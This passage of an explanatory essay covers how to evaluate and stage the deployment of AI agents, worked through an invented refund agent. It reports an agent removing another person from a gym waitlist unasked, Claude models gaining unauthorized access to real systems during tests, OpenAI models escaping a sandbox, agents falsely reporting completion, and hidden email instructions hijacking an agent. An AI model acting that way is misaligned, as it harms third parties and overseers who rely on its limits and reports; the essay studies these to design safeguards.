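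In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to conversations with customers. They also assume that an agent can't undo a milestone, but they measure how quickly it makes progress. Suppose two agents finish a task in four turns. After each turn, one has reached 25%, 50%, 50% and 100%, and the other 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%. Both average 25 percentage points of progress per turn, but the area under the progress curve is 1.75 for the faster starter and 1.0 for the other.

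The area under the progress curve is useful when an early discovery makes the rest of the job easier, as in a web search. Progress per turn suits refunds better because the order of the lookups doesn't matter. However, Chong and colleagues report the best of several trials. Like pass@k, this can hide failed attempts, which matter for an agent that has to get each customer's refund right the first time.

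In their audit of WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks, Gan and colleagues allow measured progress to fall during a run. They record both current progress and the highest progress so far, and count a milestone only if the website or a screenshot supports it. They also count overrun, the number of actions an agent takes after completing the task, excluding the one needed to answer or stop.

In the best set-up with GPT-5.5, 102 runs failed. The most common cause, in 32 of them, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new or changing strategy. In 13, the agent answered before it had the evidence. At most one run failed mainly because the agent didn't stop.

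The agent's own estimates of its progress were unreliable. In seven of the 102 failed runs, it reported completing 100% of the task. Reviewers could analyze 40 failures in which the agent had used all 25 of its actions. In these runs, verified progress peaked at 56.2% on average and never reached 100%.

Gan and colleagues suggest checking whether the task is complete, or trying something else, when progress levels off after a quick start. The shop could stop the refund agent after, say, five steps without a new milestone and hand the case to staff. It would have to test this limit, because progress also levels off when a customer takes several messages to find her order number.

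### Partial credit

Some benchmarks turn milestones into a score. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks. Each checkpoint in a task is worth a number of points that depends on its importance. The score for a task is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four of five points scores 0.5 × 4/5 + 0 = 0.4, and earning the fifth would raise its score to 1.

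The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. The extra nine percentage points came from failed tasks, on which it must have earned about 26% of the available points on average. Near misses were therefore a minority of its failures.

Partial credit is most useful when almost every agent fails. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten hacking exercises. No agent completed any of the exercises in preliminary tests, so success rates would not have distinguished the models. Checkpoints allowed the researchers to compare them, and the best model in the main study reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

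A high partial score doesn't mean the work is usable. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), agents researched a topic on the web and turned the results into slides, spreadsheets or documents. The best agent scored about 35% to 70%, depending on the measure of partial success, but fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks. Mistakes in the visual steps often made the result unusable even when the agent had passed more than half of the other checks.

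When an agent handles money, leaving a task unfinished can be worse than never starting it. Suppose the shop's refund tool only sends the money, and the agent then has to record the refund on the order. The shop gives one point each for finding the order, reading the policy, getting the customer's agreement, sending the refund and recording it.

| Invented run | Points | Score | Result for the shop |
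|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 | No money sent, and the order correctly shows no refund |
| Agent stops after the customer agrees | 3 of 5 | 0.3 | The same, but the customer now expects her money |
| Agent pays but doesn't record it | 4 of 5 | 0.4 | $80 sent, but the order shows no refund |
| Agent finishes | 5 of 5 | 1 | $80 sent and recorded |

The unrecorded payment gets the highest score of the three failures. But the next person to open the order will see no refund and may send another $80. If that happens one time in four, the mistake costs the shop $20 on average, while having staff handle the case from the start would cost $5.

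Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. For example, it considers a support agent meaningfully better if it identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund than if it fails immediately. This is reasonable because the completed steps leave nothing for staff to repair. The shop should give separate credit only for steps that are harmless by themselves, and treat paying and recording as a single milestone. It would be better still to have one tool do both.

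Milestones written for one valid route can also undercount progress on another. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their tasks so that each had only one sequence of subgoals, and each of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' exercises has a single solution path. Real requests often allow more than one. If the shop lets customers choose between a refund and a new kettle, an agent that arranges a replacement would get little credit under milestones written for the refund.

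The tester can write a set of milestones for each route and use the highest score. Adding the scores together would reward an agent that sent the customer both a refund and a new kettle. Milestones should also describe conditions rather than actions. For example, "the agent has seen how the customer paid" is better than "the agent searched by order number" because it also gives credit to an agent that searched by email address.

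### Regression suites

A new version of an agent may succeed on tasks the old one failed but fail on some the old one could do. Anthropic therefore separates two kinds of test. Capability tests contain tasks the agent struggles with, so scores start low. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. After launch, capability tasks with high pass rates can "graduate" to the regression suite, which the team reruns to check that the agent can still do them.

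One failure in the suite doesn't prove that a change broke something. If 30 of the shop's tasks have graduated and the agent passes each of them 98% of the time, it will still fail at least one task in 45% of runs of the suite. The shop should rerun the failed task several times before concluding that the new version is worse. If the pass rate has really dropped, the shop may have to withdraw some of the agent's authority as well as fix the fault.

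The shop also shouldn't move tasks into the suite too early. An agent with an 80% success rate on a task has a 33% chance of passing five trials in a row. If the shop moves the task into the suite after those five passes, a later failure will look like a regression even though the agent hasn't gotten worse.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Suppose the shop runs the old and new versions of its agent once on each of 40 tasks.

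| Invented results | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 26 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 6 |

The old version passed 28 of the 40 tasks (70%), and the new one passed 32 (80%). The new version passed six tasks that the old one had failed, but failed two that the old one had passed.

A sign test estimates how easily luck could produce such a result. It uses only the eight tasks whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, is

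p = 2 × (C(8, 6) + C(8, 7) + C(8, 8)) / 2^8 = 2 × 37 / 256 = 0.29

So a 10-point improvement on 40 tasks is weak evidence, though it doesn't show that the versions are equally good. With two losses, the new version would need ten gains to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the shop had 160 tasks and the same proportions held, with 24 gains and 8 losses, p would be 0.007.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can get an easier set. The margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 14 points, but it would have been about 19 if each version had run on its own 40 tasks.

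The same method shows that a small overall gain can include many losses. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written guidance on how to do most of the website tasks. With a limit of 25 actions, its success rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, from 57 tasks to 63. It gained 20 tasks and lost 14 (p = 0.39). In one gain, the guidance led the agent straight to the right sales report. In one loss, the agent entered the report's dates but never ran the report.

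Some of those 34 changes were probably due to luck, because each set-up ran only once per task. Agent B passes any task 80% of the time. If the shop ran it twice on the 40 tasks without changing anything, about 13 results would differ. The shop should therefore run each version several times and compare the success rates task by task.

A person should also read the transcripts of the lost tasks, because one severe violation is enough to hold back the new version.

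### False progress and false decline

A score can change when the agent hasn't, and stay the same when it has.

| Cause | Invented example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed grader | The grader starts to accept "eighty dollars" | Rises, though the agent is no better |
| Leaked tasks | A programmer adds test cases to the agent's instructions as examples | Rises, but not on new requests |
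| Changed tools | The refund tool starts to block overpayments | Fewer violations, though the model makes the same mistakes |
| Saturated test | Both versions pass all 40 tasks | Stays at 100%, even if the new version is better |
| Changed world | The shop starts selling furniture, but the tests contain only kettles and toasters | Stays the same while live results get worse |

The shop can detect a changed grader or tool by rerunning the old version alongside the new one, with the same tasks, graders and tools. If the old version's score has changed since its last test, something other than the agent caused the change. This doesn't work for leaks, saturation or a changed world, which require new tasks.

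Grading errors can make performance appear to decline. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit for one GPT-5.5 set-up from 15 actions to 25, the automatic grader's count of successes fell from 49 to 43. After people corrected the grader's mistakes, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from grading errors. The researchers warn against comparing the two limits directly.

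A saturated test can hide a new model's improvement. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review software company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then wrote new tests. Sierra's harder banking tasks likewise leave room to measure gains that tau-bench's older customer-service tasks might not show.

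The websites and systems that an agent uses also change, even when nobody changes the agent or the test. Gill and colleagues used live websites in their tasks, so they chose information that should stay the same and set a policy for repairing or retiring outdated tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals and varying the data formats and tools, because companies keep updating the systems that their agents use.

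### Two years of reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of 15 models avoids several of these problems because, within each benchmark, every model worked on the same tasks with the same agent harness. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steeply, but combined reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little.

The gains were moderate on tau-bench's airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA's research tasks. The researchers suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier, though they accept that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the way they ran the tests could also explain the difference. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they were not reliably more consistent.

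The combined score probably understates the improvement somewhat. Most models, old and new, already scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data changed format, so these two measures, which make up two thirds of the robustness score, had little room to rise. This can't explain the weak progress on consistency, where even the newest models scored well below the maximum.

### METR's time horizon

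METR's time horizon, another well-known measure, has risen much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and timed people on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

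P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

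The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Changing the tasks also changes the scores, even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Estimates are especially uncertain when a model can do nearly every task in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

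Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### How fast and slow progress can both be real

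A model can have a very long horizon at 50% success but a short one at the success rate needed for unattended work. Suppose its 50% horizon is 10 hours and β is 0.6. By the formula, its horizon is about one hour at 80% success, 15 minutes at 90%, and 17 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is only a rough guide because few tests cover that end of the curve.

The failure rate on a job of fixed length also falls much more slowly than the horizon grows. For a job that takes a person 10 minutes, with β held at 0.6, raising the horizon from 1 hour to 27 hours cuts the failure rate from 25% to 4.5%. The failure rate falls less than sixfold while the horizon grows 27-fold, and at 1,000 requests a week, 45 would still go wrong.

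The horizon also leaves out much of what the Princeton group measures. One model might always fail the same tasks, like Agent D, while another with the same horizon fails at random, like Agent C. The horizon also doesn't depend on whether a model can detect its own failures, or on how well it performs when an instruction is reworded.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. AI companies can train models directly on work that software can check, so progress on other work may be slower. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

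Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's trend implies. At 80% success, he estimates that the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived the implied horizons from a separate index of model ability rather than from METR's tests of the same models, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

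A refund takes the shop's staff about six minutes, so task length is no longer the main obstacle for current agents. A model with twice the time horizon may still promise refunds that it never issues, and the shop can find out only by running the new version on its own tasks.

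## Why limit an agent's tools at first

A shop could give its refund agent every tool on the first day, or it could start with few tools and small refunds and add more later. The argument for starting small has four premises:

1. Tests leave the rate of serious failures uncertain.
2. The expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of each failure and the number of cases.
3. Software outside the model can cap the cost of a failure and the number of cases immediately, before anyone knows the failure rate.
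4. Live use within those caps shows how often the agent fails, and its mistakes cost less than they would without caps.

If all four are true, the shop should begin with tight limits and loosen them as the evidence improves.

The first premise holds mainly because serious failures are rare and most tests are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of missing the problem. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, would miss it about 12% of the time.

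Larger tests would help, but some problems appear only in live use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades with pretend money. The agent's results can show that it stays within its limits, but they don't fully show how its orders would affect real prices or what happens when a broker's system fails.

### How much a clean record proves

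Suppose the refund agent has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

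Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had never had a disaster with a particular operation and might conclude that it was safe. They advised using it when there are more than 30 cases. For fewer cases, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence.

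| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Highest expected loss per case, if a failure costs at most $50 | Highest expected loss per case, if a failure costs at most $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | $12.94 | $1,294 |
| 300 | 1% | $0.50 | $50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.05 | $5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Less than $0.01 | $0.50 |

After 300 refunds without a failure, the shop can put the failure rate at no more than 1%. If each failure costs at most $50, the expected loss is at most about $0.50 a case. If a failure can cost $5,000, the shop needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to put the same limit on expected loss. At 1,000 requests a week, 300 cases take about two days and 30,000 take 30 weeks.

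A short record of success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, and notes that the agent could still fail a quarter of the time. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would include five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits in later decisions can lead to poor choices. Suppose a failure costs $500. After 300 clean refunds, the upper limit on the expected loss is $5 a case, which is what the shop pays staff to handle a request, so the agent seems to save nothing. But if the shop had started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, it would now estimate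 the rate at 1 in 302, for an expected loss of about $1.66 a case, and the agent would probably save money.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and similar to future ones. Repeated trials of the same task usually aren't independent. A clean record from a quiet month is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the busier weeks after Christmas. An update to the model or its instructions also makes the old record less relevant.

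The 1% bound on the agent's failure rate also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none. If the shop's reviewers catch only half of the agent's failures, 300 apparently clean cases give a bound of 2%. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected, the bound is above 7%.

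After a failure, the shop should fix the cause before restarting the count. Otherwise, even an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean cases in a row, after about 1,900 cases on average.

A clean record also shows only how the agent handles single attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes these from a campaign, in which someone tries many times and needs to succeed only once. If the refund agent wrongly pays 1% of fraudulent requests, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of being paid at least once. The shop should therefore limit how many requests each customer can make.

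The $50 figure covers only the money paid out in a wrong refund. It leaves out other harms, such as revealing a customer's address, which a cap on refunds doesn't prevent.

### Limits outside the model

The shop could write "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, but the model might misread the amount or ignore the rule. A refund tool that rejects refunds over $50 enforces the limit whatever the model does.

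*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes the same point formally. It proves that if an agent's authority has a fixed ceiling, the agent's effects stay within that ceiling even when the evidence of its competence is wrong or faked. The shop still has to make sure the ceiling is enforced.

Checking every action against an agent's permissions adds protection even when those permissions are already narrow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a task that passes through eight handoffs between agents. When every agent could use all the available authority, an agent acted outside the task's scope in 48.7% of tasks. When each agent could delegate only part of its own authority, the figure fell to 3.16%, and adding the checks cut it to 0.32%. These figures come from a mathematical model, so the rates for real agents could be very different.

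The security principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The shop might set these limits for the refund agent.

| Tool | Type of access | Invented limit | Can the shop undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read | Only the order in the current case | Not if the agent reveals the data |
| Look up the policy | Read | None | Nothing to undo |
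| Issue a refund | Write | $50 per order and 100 refunds a day | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Message the customer | Write | Only to the address on the order | No, but it can send a correction |
| Hand the case to staff | Write | None | Yes, staff can close the case |

Read access lets an agent see information, and write access lets it change it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, says that mistakes by agents with only read access mostly waste people's time or mislead them, while agents that act can make unsafe changes. It describes this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement.

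Read access can still be dangerous. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agents' permissions, scores an action on how confidential its data is, how hard it is to reverse and how widely its effects could spread. The action's risk is the highest of the three scores, whereas an average would partly hide a single high score. An order lookup changes nothing, but it can still rate as high risk because it exposes a home address.

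Limits on amounts and rates cap the total loss. With the settings in the table, the agent can send out at most $5,000 a day even if every refund is wrong. This protects the shop when many failures share one cause. If the order system started recording prices in cents, for example, the agent could get every refund that day wrong. The $50 limit has to apply to all refunds on an order combined. Otherwise an agent that can't refund $80 at once could send $50 and then $30.

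The shop can make some actions reversible by adding a delay. If the payment service held each refund for an hour, staff could cancel a wrong one before the money left. This helps only if someone notices the mistake within the hour, and honest customers have to wait longer.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A company doesn't have to let an agent issue $5,000 refunds just because the agent can handle them correctly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates an agent's capability and permission separately, each from 1 to 5. The agent's capability sets the highest level of permission it can have. Within that limit, the company chooses a level based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable.

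One of the company's systems repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates 4 for capability because it can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. It has permission level 3, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. An uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, but the company didn't restrict the system further because people can check the repaired data against the original source and reverse the repairs.

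A second system advises oil-field engineers and rates 3 for capability, but it is only allowed to make recommendations (level 2). A wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is in the well, and there is often no independent way to check the system's advice.

Separate ratings let the company raise or lower an agent's permissions without reassessing its abilities. A weaker agent can also have more freedom than a stronger one if the weaker agent's job is narrow enough. Zheng and colleagues describe a sensible way to set permissions, but they don't show that it prevents harm, because they don't compare results at different permission levels.

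### The advice from six security agencies

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends that organizations increase an agent's access and independence gradually, and reduce them after failures. Under the guidance, a person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

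In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee isn't in the group allowed to delete them. If the agent could write only to the files that updates need, the deletion would fail.

The guidance tells organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature. It also suggests considering simpler alternatives to agents, such as eliminating a low-value process. The guidance is expert advice and includes no data on how much the limits reduce losses. A strict reading would rule out the refund agent, because customers' addresses are sensitive. The shop would have to decide whether a $50 limit and access to one order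 at a time make the work low-risk enough.

### The gym waiting list

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026 that shows what can happen without such limits. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to book gym classes, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym intended. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place and told Andrew it had done so as a test.

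According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the booking system had nothing to stop one user from canceling another's reservation. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it to find out. With read-only access to the waiting list, it could have reported his position but couldn't have removed anyone. A tool that could book and cancel only Andrew's own classes would also have protected the other customer. The gym should have enforced that limit itself, but a company can't rely on every outside system to restrict what its agent can do. This is a single case known from press reports, so it doesn't show how often agents act this way.

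### Test environments need limits too

A test can do real damage if the agent's tools reach real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

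Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its checks before release hadn't warned of misbehavior this severe, which supports the first premise. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, which supports the third premise.

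The incidents were also rare. The first three involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had almost a 99% chance of containing none of the six.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks testers to block internet access by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor runs so they can stop them. One barrier may not be enough even when testers set it up correctly. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

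The refund agent's tests need the same care. If a programmer mistakenly connected the test refund tool to the live payment service, the agent would send customers real money. An $80 refund is due in 20 of the tasks, so five correct trials of each would send out $8,000. Before every test, the shop should check that the tool can't reach the live service.

### When harmless tools combine

Tools that seem harmless separately can do damage together. The order lookup only reads data and the message tool only sends text, but an agent with both can send one customer's address to another. The six agencies also warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody expected.

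The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) describes a particularly risky combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. A stranger could hide instructions in an email that tell the agent to send them private data. The refund agent has all three because it reads order records, reads customers' messages, and can reply.

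The shop therefore has to review the tools as a set. This is easier with fewer tools, because five tools form ten pairs and 20 tools form 190. The shop can also prevent a dangerous combination by restricting one part of it. If the lookup works only for the current customer's order and messages go only to that customer, the agent has no other customer's data to reveal.

### What the limits cost

Tight limits also send more work to staff. With a $50 limit, the agent has to pass the $80 kettle refund to staff even though it could have handled it correctly.

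Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a week and pays staff $5 for each case they handle. The totals below are the staff cost plus the highest expected loss, assuming that every failure costs the full limit.

| Refund limit (invented example) | Requests the agent handles | Staff cost per week | Total after 300 clean cases | Total after 3,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 600 | $2,000 | $2,300 | $2,030 |
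| $100 | 900 | $500 | $1,400 | $590 |
| $500 | 990 | $50 | $5,000 | $545 |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

After 300 clean cases, the $100 limit has the lowest total cost, and it still would if the shop used the estimate of 1 in 302 instead of the upper bound. After 3,000 clean cases, the $500 limit is slightly cheaper. A limit can therefore be too low as well as too high, and the best limit rises as the evidence improves.

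Waiting too long to raise a limit also costs money and makes more customers wait for a person. If the shop keeps the $50 limit after 3,000 clean cases when it could have moved to $100, it loses about $1,440 a week. But limits can also get an agent into use sooner. A shop that required 30,000 clean cases before letting the agent issue refunds of any size would have to check the agent's work for 30 weeks. With a low limit, a few days of checking might be enough to start.

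### Whether early behavior predicts later behavior

An agent's record with few tools may be weak evidence of how it will behave with more. If the agent can't issue refunds, its record can't show whether it would issue one twice. Even 3,000 error-free refunds under $50 may include few orders with several items or payment methods. The totals in the table are based on the assumption that larger refunds are no harder, which the shop would have to test.

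Removing a reviewer also changes the conditions the agent works under. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record of approved actions measures the failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review. If staff correct a wrong amount before approving it, the record doesn't show the agent's error.

This objection weakens the fourth premise, because some evidence from limited use won't apply to broader use. The shop should start a new count whenever it adds a tool, raises a limit or removes a reviewer. It can also test the agent with all its tools in isolation while the live version has only a few. The six agencies also recommend testing agents with different tools and levels of autonomy.

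The third premise holds even if the agent's behavior changes. If the agent gets worse when the limit rises from $50 to $100, each wrong refund still costs at most $100. The shop loses that protection if the limits only ever go up. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* warns that an agent's authority tends to rise to the maximum allowed and stay there unless permissions expire. The shop could give each new permission an end date and renew it only if the agent has needed it and used it correctly.

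## Stages of deployment and the evidence for moving between them

If the shop plans to raise its refund agent's limits over time, it has to decide what evidence would justify each increase. The usual approach is to release the agent in stages, each giving it more authority than the last. The shop sets a promotion rule in advance, which defines what the evidence must show before the agent moves to the next stage.

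### Six stages

| Stage | What the refund agent may do | What the shop measures | What the stage can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Read old requests and propose actions | Share of proposals that are correct | What would have happened after a different action |
| Sandbox | Use copies of the tools with simulated customers | Success, consistency, recovery, violations and escalations | How real customers behave, and how often live tools fail |
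| Shadow mode | Read live requests and propose actions that nobody carries out | Share of correct proposals on the live mix of requests | How a customer would have answered the agent's message |
| Action after approval | Act once a member of staff approves | Approvals, edits, rejections and review time | How the agent performs without a reviewer |
| Limited live release | Handle a small random share of requests alone, up to $50 each | Results compared with those of staff | Very rare failures, and seasons it hasn't worked through |
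| Independent action within fixed limits | Handle all requests of the approved kinds alone | Random audits, complaints and repeat contacts | Whether higher limits or new tools would be safe |

Replay takes few resources and uses real cases, but the shop has to restore each record to its state when the customer wrote, or the agent will see the refund that staff later paid. Staff and agent may also choose different actions that are both right. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the technology company T-Tech. On past sessions, its model matched the recorded action in 65% of steps. During live work, staff accepted 87% of the clicks and 92% of the chat transfers it suggested, but only 51% of the messages to customers. The figures cover different mixes of actions,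 so they don't show how often replay counted a correct action as wrong.

The kettle task, the injected faults and the repeated trials should all be run in the sandbox. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions by itself and another to test whether an attacker can get it past the controls.

Shadow mode adds real customers, but they talk only to staff. Suppose the agent proposes offering $80 for the kettle, but the employee asks for a photo instead. The customer sends the photo, and the shop doesn't learn how she would have answered the offer. The shop can show the agent the real conversation so far and grade its next proposal, but it can't observe the agent handling a whole case. If 95% of proposals are correct and a case takes six steps, the agent might complete 74% of cases without an error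 (0.95^6), but this is only a guess because one mistake can make the next more likely.

Because nothing takes effect, the shop can run the agent several times on the same live request and check whether it proposes the same action each time. The shop can also include requests far above the $50 limit. But it has to make sure that a proposal really has no effect. In a hypothetical case from the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that should only draft replies starts closing tickets, because the ticketing system can mark a case as resolved when someone replies or reroutes it.

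In the approval stage, customers answer the agent's own messages for the first time. The approvals and rejections are imperfect evidence because reviewers may approve out of habit or reject good work. Borovkov's team analyzed 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% of the rejections reflected the operator's preferences or optional steps. A shop that counted every rejection as an error would make its agent look worse than it is.

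Software teams call a limited live release a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank started each new version of an agent on 1% of traffic. That works for a company with more than 100 million users, but the shop gets only 1,000 requests a week. At 1%, the agent would handle ten requests a week and take 30 weeks to reach 300 cases. At 5%, it would take six weeks. The shop should choose the requests at random, because it can learn little from comparing the agent with staff if the agent gets the easy ones.

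Once the agent handles every request of a certain kind, the shop can no longer compare the agent's work with how staff handle similar cases. The shop could keep sending a few of these requests to staff. The Government of Canada recommends having experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand, which also shows whether the experts are losing their skills.

### Promotion rules for the refund agent

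The most important promotion is from action after approval to limited live release, when the agent first acts alone. The shop might set these five conditions for it.

| Measure (invented) | Evidence | Threshold | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 100 sandbox tasks, five trials each | All five trials correct on at least 90 tasks | 94 |
| Recovery | 100 sandbox runs with a faulty tool | At least 95 end correctly or with an honest handover, and no customer is paid twice | 97, no double payments |
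| Serious violations | 600 live cases in the approval stage | The agent proposes none | None |
| Missed escalations | 100 sandbox tasks that need a person | At most 2 missed | 6 missed |
| Staff load | The same 600 live cases | The agent hands over at most 20% | 9% |

The agent fails because it missed six escalations, but a simple average would not show this. Expressed as percentages where higher is better, its results are 94, 97, 100, 94 and 91. They average 95.2%, compared with 92.6% for an agent that only just met every threshold. But a low staff load doesn't make up for failing to escalate refunds that only a manager may approve, and the load may be low partly because the agent doesn't ask when it should.

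Qi and colleagues warn about agents that do well on average but fail in rare, foreseeable conditions. They recommend setting hard limits on catastrophic events and rule violations, then comparing success, speed and cost only among agents that stay within those limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a draft standard for banks. An agent that fails any required minimum can't get a reliability profile, however good its average performance.

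The staff-load threshold is necessary because an agent could meet the other safety thresholds by handing over every difficult case. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of agents that help keep online services running, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that a system can raise its success rate by attempting only easy incidents. They recommend reporting how many cases were eligible and how many the system attempted. Gupta and colleagues note the same trade-off at Nubank, where a team could raise customer satisfaction with the agent by sending frustrated customers to staff.

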